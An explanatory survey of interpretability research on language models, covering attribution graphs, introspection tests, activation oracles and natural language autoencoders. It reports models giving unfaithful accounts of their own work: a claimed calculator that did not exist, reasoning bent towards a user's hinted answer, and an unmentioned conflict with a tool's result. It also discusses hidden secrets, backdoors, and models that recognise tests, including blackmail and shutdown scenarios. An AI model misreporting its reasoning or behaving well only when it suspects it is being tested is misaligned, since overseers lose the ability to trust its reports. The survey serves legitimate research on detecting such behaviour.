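In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had two branches. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which promote naming a capital. Both branches led to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

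The researchers changed the answer to "Sacramento" by swapping in California features taken from a version of the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Some swaps with places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that the second step is partly specialised for states.

Work with other methods supports the same order of events. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models got two-step questions wrong because they identified the linking entity too late. Copying an activation from a later layer into an earlier one gave the model more layers to work with and corrected some of these errors.

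The graph's direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, which skip Texas, are less certain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose true computation was known, and found that the sparsity penalty encouraged the transcoder to represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The transcoder could therefore have created some of the apparent shortcut. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because this bias would tend to hide the step and because the swap worked in the original model.

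### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that it considered possible rhymes in advance instead of looking for one only at the end of the line.

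Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write towards "habit" instead. The plan also affected earlier words, since the "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which leads into the comparison. The intervention changed the final word only when applied at the line break.

The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly sampled poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the line that had ended in "peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line no longer rhymed, but it still made sense and led to the inserted word.

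They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model didn't always plan or the transcoder lacked features for some of the words. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen later set out two conditions for planning. The model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must affect the text. The "rabbit" example meets both conditions.

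### Arithmetic by an unstated method

For 36 + 59, the graph had parallel paths. One estimated the answer as "near 92". Another used only the last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and determined that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

When the researchers suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. This fits the graph well, because the answer stayed roughly the same size and its last digit became that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The interventions confirm that the paths are separate, but the graph does not predict every digit.

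The researchers also recomputed the graph for the conversation in which the model described carrying the one. They found the same features, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method. The explanation was partly right, since the model did handle the last digits separately, but the graph showed it roughly estimating the total instead of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process.

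The same features were active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a list of citations, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding, and the feature for 6 plus 9 helped to produce the answer, 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the year to 1998. Nothing in the citation shows that the model had added anything.

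### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues compared the trigonometry example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the value 0.8 to reach a user's suggested answer, with two other cases. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423 with no hint. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation.

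In the third case, which included a hint, the model was going to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph traced its value for the cosine, 0.8, to the hinted answer of 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the number in the hint, the written reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at the answer the user had suggested, while on the square-root problem the model always found the correct root. This second test is useful because it supports what the graph implied without needing access to the model's internals.

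The graph did not show why the model used the hint. The researchers also already had a clear idea of what they might find, so the case doesn't show that the method would uncover a motive they did not suspect. In the calculator case, the missing calculation could have happened in parts of the model that the graph does not cover.

### Reasoning models and long outputs

Each of these graphs explains a single token, while a reasoning model may write thousands. Hu and colleagues reduced the problem by studying only what reasoning training had changed. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model derived from it, and trained a transcoder $T$ to reproduce the difference between their MLPs:

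$$\text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(h) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h) + T(h)$$

The difference was much simpler than a whole MLP. Between 0.1 and 10 active features per token were enough to represent it, whereas an ordinary transcoder uses 20–200.

On one competition problem, the reasoning model reached the correct answer, 70, after about 1,100 tokens, and its most likely next token was "Wait". In the attribution graph, "Wait" depended mainly on features that promote hesitation words and on features tied to the formatting of the prompt. The number 70 made no meaningful contribution, and no feature in $T$ seemed to check the answer or represent doubt, though a reader would probably take "Wait" to mean that the model was checking its answer.

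Hu and colleagues then removed all 5,623 features of these two types, about 2.5% of the total. The frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens, and responses became about half as long. Accuracy didn't change on three of four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. Suppressing the features in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses but reduced accuracy more.

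Some written hesitation in this model therefore appears to be a habit. However, the graph does not break down the base model's MLPs, which could still be checking the answer. Boppana and colleagues found more reconsideration in responses where their probe was less confident of the answer, so hesitation in larger models probably carries some information.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They built a graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's chain of thought and used a classifier to predict from the graph whether the written step was wrong. The classifier's inputs were measurements such as the number of active features, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. The table compares this method with the best of ten others, which used output probabilities or activations.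 The last two columns give the share of correct steps wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of wrong steps.

| Type of problem | AUROC, graphs | AUROC, best other | False alarms, graphs | False alarms, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% | 63% |
| School maths problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% | 86% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors that the other methods missed, but the false-alarm rates are far too high for routine monitoring. The signs of error also differed between types of problem. The researchers corrected some faulty steps by changing individual features, so at least some of the signs had a causal role. They consider the method to require too much computation for everyday use. Another limitation is that it detects incorrect steps, which may still be faithful to the model's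 computation.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) handles long outputs by building a graph of tokens instead of internal features. The graph estimates how the prompt and earlier parts of an answer influence later parts. It can show that a conclusion depended on a hint rather than the written derivation, but it cannot be used to identify an intermediate concept that the model never wrote.

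### Objections and replies

Error terms are a problem because they affect other nodes but have no inputs, so the graph can't explain them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace why the model refused. They argue that an incomplete graph can still identify a real step, which interventions in the original model can confirm. This is reasonable for the Texas swap, but it doesn't help when the important step is inside the error term. Larger transcoders reduce the errors, with diminishing returns.

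A graph can show only concepts for which the transcoder has learned a feature. A larger dictionary of features covers more concepts but also splits existing ones across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They group split features manually and hope that dictionaries with several levels of generality will work better. Graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, a model may invent an answer because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features. Comparing two similar prompts can reveal such a feature if it is active on one of them. Because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing suspicious in a model would be only modest evidence that it is safe.

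The original graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. In a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph explains the next word, "Sally", by pointing to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't explain why the model looked there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. An attention score depends on the activation at the position that is looking, $h_q$, and the one it looks at, $h_k$. If both are sums of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

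$$h_q^{\top}W_{QK}h_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,u_i^{\top}W_{QK}v_j$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the feature strengths at the two positions, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. The full calculation adds bias and error terms. In the example, features for the name of an aunt or uncle were important at "Sally". When the researchers removed these features' effect on the relevant attention scores, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

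The method also helped with multiple-choice questions, where the earlier graphs had shown only that the model copied the letter "B". Kamath and colleagues found that attention favoured the option with "correct answer" features, and that moving these features to a wrong option could change the model's choice. But positions compete for attention, and the method doesn't automatically show why the model ignored the other positions. It also uses SAEs in place of transcoders, so attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for interpretable components in the space where attention scores are computed.

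Labour is the most practical obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced person can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting the interventions. They argue that starting a research project from scratch for each behaviour would take far longer. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers at several organisations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method. The website Neuronpedia offers ready-made graphs for some models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes a way to group and label features automatically. Ameisen and colleagues had also tried automatic grouping, but no method they tested could produce all the groupings they needed.

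## Training language models to describe activations

Lenses return lists of words and sparse autoencoders return lists of features, so a person still has to work out how the items fit together. A sentence such as "the second line will probably end in 'rabbit'" would be easier to use. Researchers have tried to get such sentences from language models, which already process activations whenever they run.

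### Asking the model itself

The simplest approach is to ask a model what is in its own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) did this after adding a known concept to the activations, so that the model's answers could be checked. To get a vector for "all caps", Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those on a control prompt. Lindsey then told the model that a thought might have been injected into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting.

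Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models tested, detecting and naming the injected concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and injection strength. In 100 trials with no injection, the production models never reported an injected concept.

A model could pass this test without any access to its activations. If the vector made it write about shouting, it could infer the injection from that text. Lindsey therefore requires that a self-report be accurate, that it depend causally on the internal state, and that this influence not run through text the model has already written. The reports met the last condition because the model mentioned the injection at the start of its reply, before the vector had affected the text.

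Lindsey's definition also requires the model to represent the fact that it has a thought, not just express it. The experiment gives only indirect evidence of this. A vector for shouting may make the model more likely to say "shouting", but it doesn't obviously make the model answer "yes" when asked about unexpected thoughts.

Another experiment tested whether models use such information without being asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write "bread".

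However, much of a self-report may be invented. The model in the first experiment described the injected thought as "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm. Tests on large open models suggest that detecting an injection and identifying it are separate abilities. Those models sometimes detected something unusual but could not identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

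Self-reports also depend on how a model was trained and what it has been told. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection of injected concepts was strongest when a model was in its trained assistant role. They conclude that the ability comes largely from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Latent Introspection*, a model answered that nothing had been injected, while the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection works in AI raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. The information its answers gave about which of nine concepts had been injected rose from 0.62 to 1.05 bits, compared with a maximum of about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally likely.

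A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its activations contain nothing unusual. Training can help. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report concepts briefly injected into its activations, and the model could also report concepts, such as "volcano", that were not used in this training. But all these experiments used vectors that researchers had added, and the thoughts a model produces by itself may be harder to report. A model that is hiding something might also answer dishonestly. Most work on describing activations therefore uses a second model to read them.

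### Training a model to answer questions

Two early methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, take an activation from the model under study (the target) and insert it into a prompt that asks a second copy of the model to describe it. Both methods are brittle because neither trains the copy to interpret a middle-layer activation where a word would normally be.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained the second copy to describe activations. They needed activations with known contents, so they followed instructions such as "Imagine you are a pirate" with ordinary requests, such as a question about the colour of the sky. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the dialogues and a set of questions and answers about them, such as how the assistant would speak ("Like a pirate"). The dataset has 16,732 items, of which 4,670 concern goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 information supplied in the prompt.

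The trained copy, called the decoder, receives activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ from the target's middle layers in place of words, followed by a question. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the known answer more probable:

$$\max_\phi \; \log p_\phi(\text{answer} \mid h_1, \dots, h_n, \text{question})$$

If the decoder always received the activations at the word "pirate" in the instruction, it could learn only to read off that word. Pan and colleagues therefore often gave it only the activations from the request that followed. Attention still carries traces of the instruction into those activations.

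The decoder was tested on assistants with hidden instructions to play a famous person. It was given only activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 was given both the messages and the assistant's replies. When all 25 candidates were scientists, the decoder's accuracy was 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's. With a more varied list of characters, the difference was only 2.7 points. In one of the harder cases, the replies hinted at codebreaking, which fits both Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, and only the decoder correctly identified Shannon. The decoder also beat SelfIE, which doesn't train a decoder, by more than 75 points on both lists.

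### Activation oracles

The decoder in *LatentQA* had a narrow training set. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples to train models that could answer more general questions. They call such a model an activation oracle. The training data had three parts:

| Task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before or after these activations? |
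| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Hidden instructions, from *LatentQA* | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |

The first task needs no human labels, since any text supplies its own answers. The oracle receives activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt. After the second layer, the researchers add each target activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$, scaled to the same length:

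$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, as well as the difference between two activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle's training included no activations from these versions, but it identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed instructions that appeared in its prompt only in encoded form. The oracle recovered them in 59% of cases, and the best earlier method in 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did at least as well as the best method that used only the model's outputs.

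Both the variety and the quantity of the training data helped. When the researchers kept the total at 400,000 examples but took 60% of them from the text-prediction task, results improved on most tests. Results improved further when they used all one million examples.

The oracles cannot indicate when they are guessing, because Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty. The oracles often gave an answer even when their confidence was low. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. One rewording replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern.

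The second question suggests its own answer, so an oracle can say yes just because yes is plausible. If the question is open, the oracle can make up an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, an oracle made up an unrelated story about choosing a memorable brand name. They used a single, narrow set of questions for this training, which probably made both problems worse.

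### Does the description add anything to the prompt?

A description can be correct and still tell developers nothing new, because they usually have the text that the target model read. If a decoder only recovers that text from the activations and answers from its own general knowledge, developers could get the same answer by giving the text to any capable model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) first raised this objection in 2025, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They use "privileged information" to mean anything that can be learned from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

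Li and colleagues began with a benchmark that earlier work had used to show that decoders succeed. Its questions are about simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The researchers compared two methods of reading activations against a copy of the same model that had not been trained to read activations and saw only the original text and the question. The table gives the average accuracy across six kinds of fact.

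| Method | Input besides the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LatentQA* decoder | Activations at every token | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 38% | 27% |
| Untrained model | Original text | 64% | 68% |

Since neither method did better than answering from the text alone, good scores on this benchmark can't show that a decoder has found information in the activations that isn't in the text. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the activations at one layer of Llama. An ordinary copy of Llama answered the questions using these imperfect reconstructions, and its average accuracy was again 64%. A decoder could therefore do well on the benchmark by recovering the prompt, although the experiment doesn't show that decoders work this way.

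For a stricter test, the researchers gave the target model knowledge that the decoder lacked by training it on biographies of invented people. They then gave the decoder activations from prompts about those people. In one version of the dataset, each person's attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with their name, and the *LatentQA* decoder identified the country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the decoder's answers fitted the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. When both the names and the attributes were invented, the decoder gave no correct answers.

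Li and colleagues next trained the decoder on invented biographies too. Its average accuracy was 24% when the target also knew the facts and 27% when the target had never learned them. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But a decoder that reported only what the target knew should have done worse in the second case, so this decoder's answers evidently came from its own knowledge or from guessing.

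Karvonen and colleagues replied with a similar test. They trained target models on biographies of 100 invented people with shuffled attributes and used oracles that had never seen these biographies. Across three open models, average accuracy on open-ended questions, such as a person's favourite food, rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. Because the prompt contained only a name, the improvement suggests that the oracles read some knowledge from the activations. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but oracles with less varied training did about as well.

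An accuracy of 14% is low, but the facts may have been hard to read from the target models' activations. These models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on the same questions in yes-or-no form. The secret-word result is stronger evidence that oracles can read privileged information, because the word did not appear in the prompt. The experiments show that activation readers can convey information beyond the input text but often don't, and that the fluency of an answer doesn't show whether it contains such information.

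The same problem arises with unverbalised reasoning. Suppose an activation encodes only that the prompt mentions an animal that spins webs. A decoder could infer "spider" on its own and wrongly attribute that step to the target model. To rule this out, researchers have to intervene on the target model.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training LatentQA and activation oracles requires questions with known answers, which limits it to information that researchers already know how to label. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which removes this requirement. It consists of two language models, each starting as a copy of the target model. One turns an activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. If the second model can rebuild the original activation accurately, the text must have preserved much of the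 activation's information.

The first model, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt to describe the activation $h$, which is inserted in place of one token. It then writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. Its input doesn't include the target's prompt or a question.

The second model is the reconstructor, which keeps only the target's layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$, and a learned linear transformation turns its last activation into an estimate, $\hat h = R(z)$. Both models train to reduce the squared error between the original and the estimate, after the original has been scaled to length 1:

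$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average}\;\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor can learn from this error directly, as in ordinary regression, because a small change in its parameters produces a small change in $\hat h$. The verbaliser can't, because it chooses separate words, and no smooth path leads from one word to another. It therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases as the error falls:

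$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

Suppose the verbaliser writes two descriptions of the same activation. The reconstructor's estimate has an error of 0.6 when it is given "a poem", and 0.3 when it is given "a comic poem about a hungry animal, probably ending in 'rabbit'". The second description gets a higher reward, so training makes descriptions like it more likely. In practice, the researchers based the reward on a logarithm of the error and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its initial way of writing.

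That initial way of writing was essential because an untrained copy of the target produces nonsense when given a middle-layer activation among its input words. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would need to be thinking about at each cut. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cuts, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries were informed guesses about the target's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases.

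They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with the variance of the activations around their average $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\text{average}\;\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

If the average error is 0.3 and the variance is 1.0, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the average activation gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start alone typically reached 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8. The FVE is a score for the whole description, so a description can have a high FVE and still contain false statements.

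The reconstruction error doesn't depend on whether the text is readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their FVE rose. To look for a less obvious code, the researchers altered finished descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. These changes should have lowered the FVE more if the models were using a code that depended on exact wording or order. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, but that also removes ordinary content.

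### Comparing descriptions with other evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot to see whether Claude Opus 4.6 plans its rhyme as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results to steer the model:

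$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. When the strength was high enough, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the NLA read the layer at which earlier work had located the plan. The NLA for Opus 4.6 may therefore have read a layer where the plan has less influence.

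Adding a direction associated with "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse" without changing any plan. A second steering experiment, on a model's awareness of how it would be graded, avoided this problem because the edited description did not contain the new answer.

Another case came from a pre-release safety review of Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had later relied on that result.

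The verbaliser could have recovered the problem from the activation and calculated 491 itself, but an attribution graph gave independent evidence that the model had calculated it. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

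The NLA also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language the model would later use and almost never any other foreign language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply, and they then found such examples in the training data.

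This is a good example of what NLAs are useful for. Nobody would have thought to ask an activation oracle whether the model believed that the user's first language was Russian, and the question itself might have biased the oracle towards answering yes. An NLA isn't given a question that could bias its description.

The broader tests are less informative about privileged information. On five tasks with known answers, NLA descriptions became more useful as training progressed, though on one classification task the improvement for Opus 4.6 was only from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all five, so these tests don't answer the objection that Li and colleagues raised.

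### False details

NLA descriptions often contain statements that anyone can disprove by reading the prompt. One description for the carrot couplet quoted a line about a verse "that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. To study these errors, they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each verifiable claim in the descriptions.

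Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about specific details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a particular set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention. Like most of the false claims, this one was close to the passage's subject.

Claims were also more likely to be true the more often they recurred. The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim made at the final token. The result makes sense if invented details vary between descriptions while real content persists. But repetition doesn't prove that a claim is true, because a bias in the verbaliser could produce the same error at every token.

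A third source of evidence is the reconstructor's output, which should get worse when a claim that reflects something in the activation is deleted. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

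With more training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, while the FVE rose and the quality of the writing declined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that appear at several tokens, and confirm important findings with other methods.

All three clues come from claims about the prompt, which a reader can check against the prompt's text. The clues may also work for claims that can't be checked this way, such as that the model is planning a rhyme or doubts a tool's result, but the experiments did not test this.

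### Can a description recover a hidden calculation?

A maths problem solved without written working is a harder test, since the verbaliser has to describe several connected steps. In 2026, researchers ran such a test on the public NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, using about 900 problems from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and then the problem, stated five times, and the model had to answer immediately. The NLA described the activation at the last position before the answer, taken from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Five runs of Claude Opus 4.7 graded whether each description revealed the model's method, its intermediate values and a coherent path to its answer.

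The researchers concluded that the NLAs could reveal such reasoning "possibly, but definitely not reliably". One of the best descriptions came from Gemma, on a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the formula for a slope, the value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Another description, on a problem about the number of diagonals in an octagon, gave the general formula and the answer, 20, but neither of the intermediate numbers that a person would calculate. Gemma may have used the formula, or it may have retrieved a memorised answer along with the formula.

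Many descriptions listed several methods and numbers, most of them irrelevant, and the model's answer often appeared among other candidates with nothing to single it out. Part of the difficulty was that Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%, so in many cases there may have been little reasoning to find. Each model solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems, and even there the descriptions rarely gave a coherent account.

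Wrong answers make a good test because a verbaliser that only solves the problem itself would not reproduce the target's particular mistake. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers. Only about 3% of the descriptions hinted, even ambiguously, at what had gone wrong, and only two pointed to a mistake reasonably clearly.

In one of those two, the task was to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The description referred to pseudoprimes, which are composite numbers that pass certain tests for primes, and 561 is a well-known example. When the researchers edited the description to state the right task and steered with the difference, Gemma gave the correct answer.

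A control experiment weakened this seemingly strong evidence that the description had found the cause. The researchers tried the same kind of correction on 65 promising problems, and it worked on 11. Steering with the correction for a different, randomly chosen problem worked on 10. Apparently, disturbing the activation was often sufficient to change a wrong answer, regardless of the correction's content. Opus 4.7 could also guess the pseudoprime mistake from the problem and Gemma's answer, without seeing the description.

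The reconstructions point to the same weakness. Qwen solved 39 of the easiest problems, and for 29 of them its NLA's reconstruction was further from the true activation than a fixed vector, the average direction for these problems. Much of this error was a constant offset. Once the researchers corrected for it, more than three quarters of Qwen's reconstructions were closer to the true activation than the fixed vector, so the descriptions carried some information about which problem the model was solving. But when the researchers changed only the key number in a problem, Qwen's reconstructions hardly reflected the change, and a description that misses the numbers can't reliably explain a calculation.

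The researchers also tried an activation oracle on a related model, Qwen3 8B. Its answers were less cluttered than the NLAs' descriptions and sometimes set out a correct solution step by step. At other times it wrote a fluent solution to a different problem, occasionally with the same final answer. The graders mistakenly gave one of these solutions their highest mark. The wording of the question mattered again, and "What is the model computing? Show each step." worked far better than close variants.

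The result may not hold for the largest models. These open models are much weaker at unaided maths than Opus 4.6, and their NLAs may be less accurate. But the 491 case, the best evidence of a hidden calculation in Opus 4.6, involves one intermediate result, not a series of steps.

### Inferences the verbaliser may add

When an NLA describes a sensible chain of steps, the verbaliser may have come up with those steps itself. It is a complete language model, so it could make up a plausible solution from a rough idea of the problem and the answer. In the maths test, the real descriptions produced no better reconstructions than such guesswork could reasonably have achieved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a verbaliser may describe structure that the activation doesn't contain. They also note that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence.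 Linear probes and sparse autoencoders use much simpler operations, which leave less room for invention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA has less opportunity for such inferences than the target model would have if asked a follow-up question, because the verbaliser receives one activation, while the target could process the whole conversation again. Such inferences are still possible, because one activation can contain enough information to identify a problem.

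The reconstruction error only partly discourages unsupported claims. It rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activation, but a plausible extra sentence may barely change the reconstruction and so incur little penalty. For example, if the activation contains "spins webs" and the description adds "spider", the reconstructor may return much the same vector as it would without the addition. The rate of false claims stayed steady during training, which suggests that the penalty for unsupported claims is weak.

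### Information that may not fit into words

The opposite risk is that an activation contains something the verbaliser can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to state its own trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it. The researchers don't know whether an NLA would find such information, but they report that this has not been an obstacle in their safety reviews so far.

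An FVE of 0.6–0.8 also means the reconstructions miss 20–40% of the variance. Some of this may be noise, but the size of a difference between activations is a poor guide to its importance. Two versions of a maths problem that differ in one number may have very similar activations but different answers. An NLA could lose that difference and still have a high FVE.

NLAs may capture more than linear probes and sparse autoencoders, because a verbaliser isn't limited to fixed directions and can in principle read more complicated patterns. But an NLA reads one activation at a time, like a lens or a probe, so it can't replace an attribution graph for tracing how the model got from one step to the next.

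## Detecting unspoken awareness of tests and graders

Developers test a new model by placing it in situations where it could misbehave. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in real use. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, and if it doesn't write down its suspicion, developers can't tell from the transcript.

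In October 2025, this problem led Anthropic to omit most of the scores for one group of tests from Claude Haiku 4.5's system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. The tests tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. According to the explanation quoted in Willison (2025), Haiku 4.5 had often written that these scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected it to be just as aware of being tested when it didn't say so.

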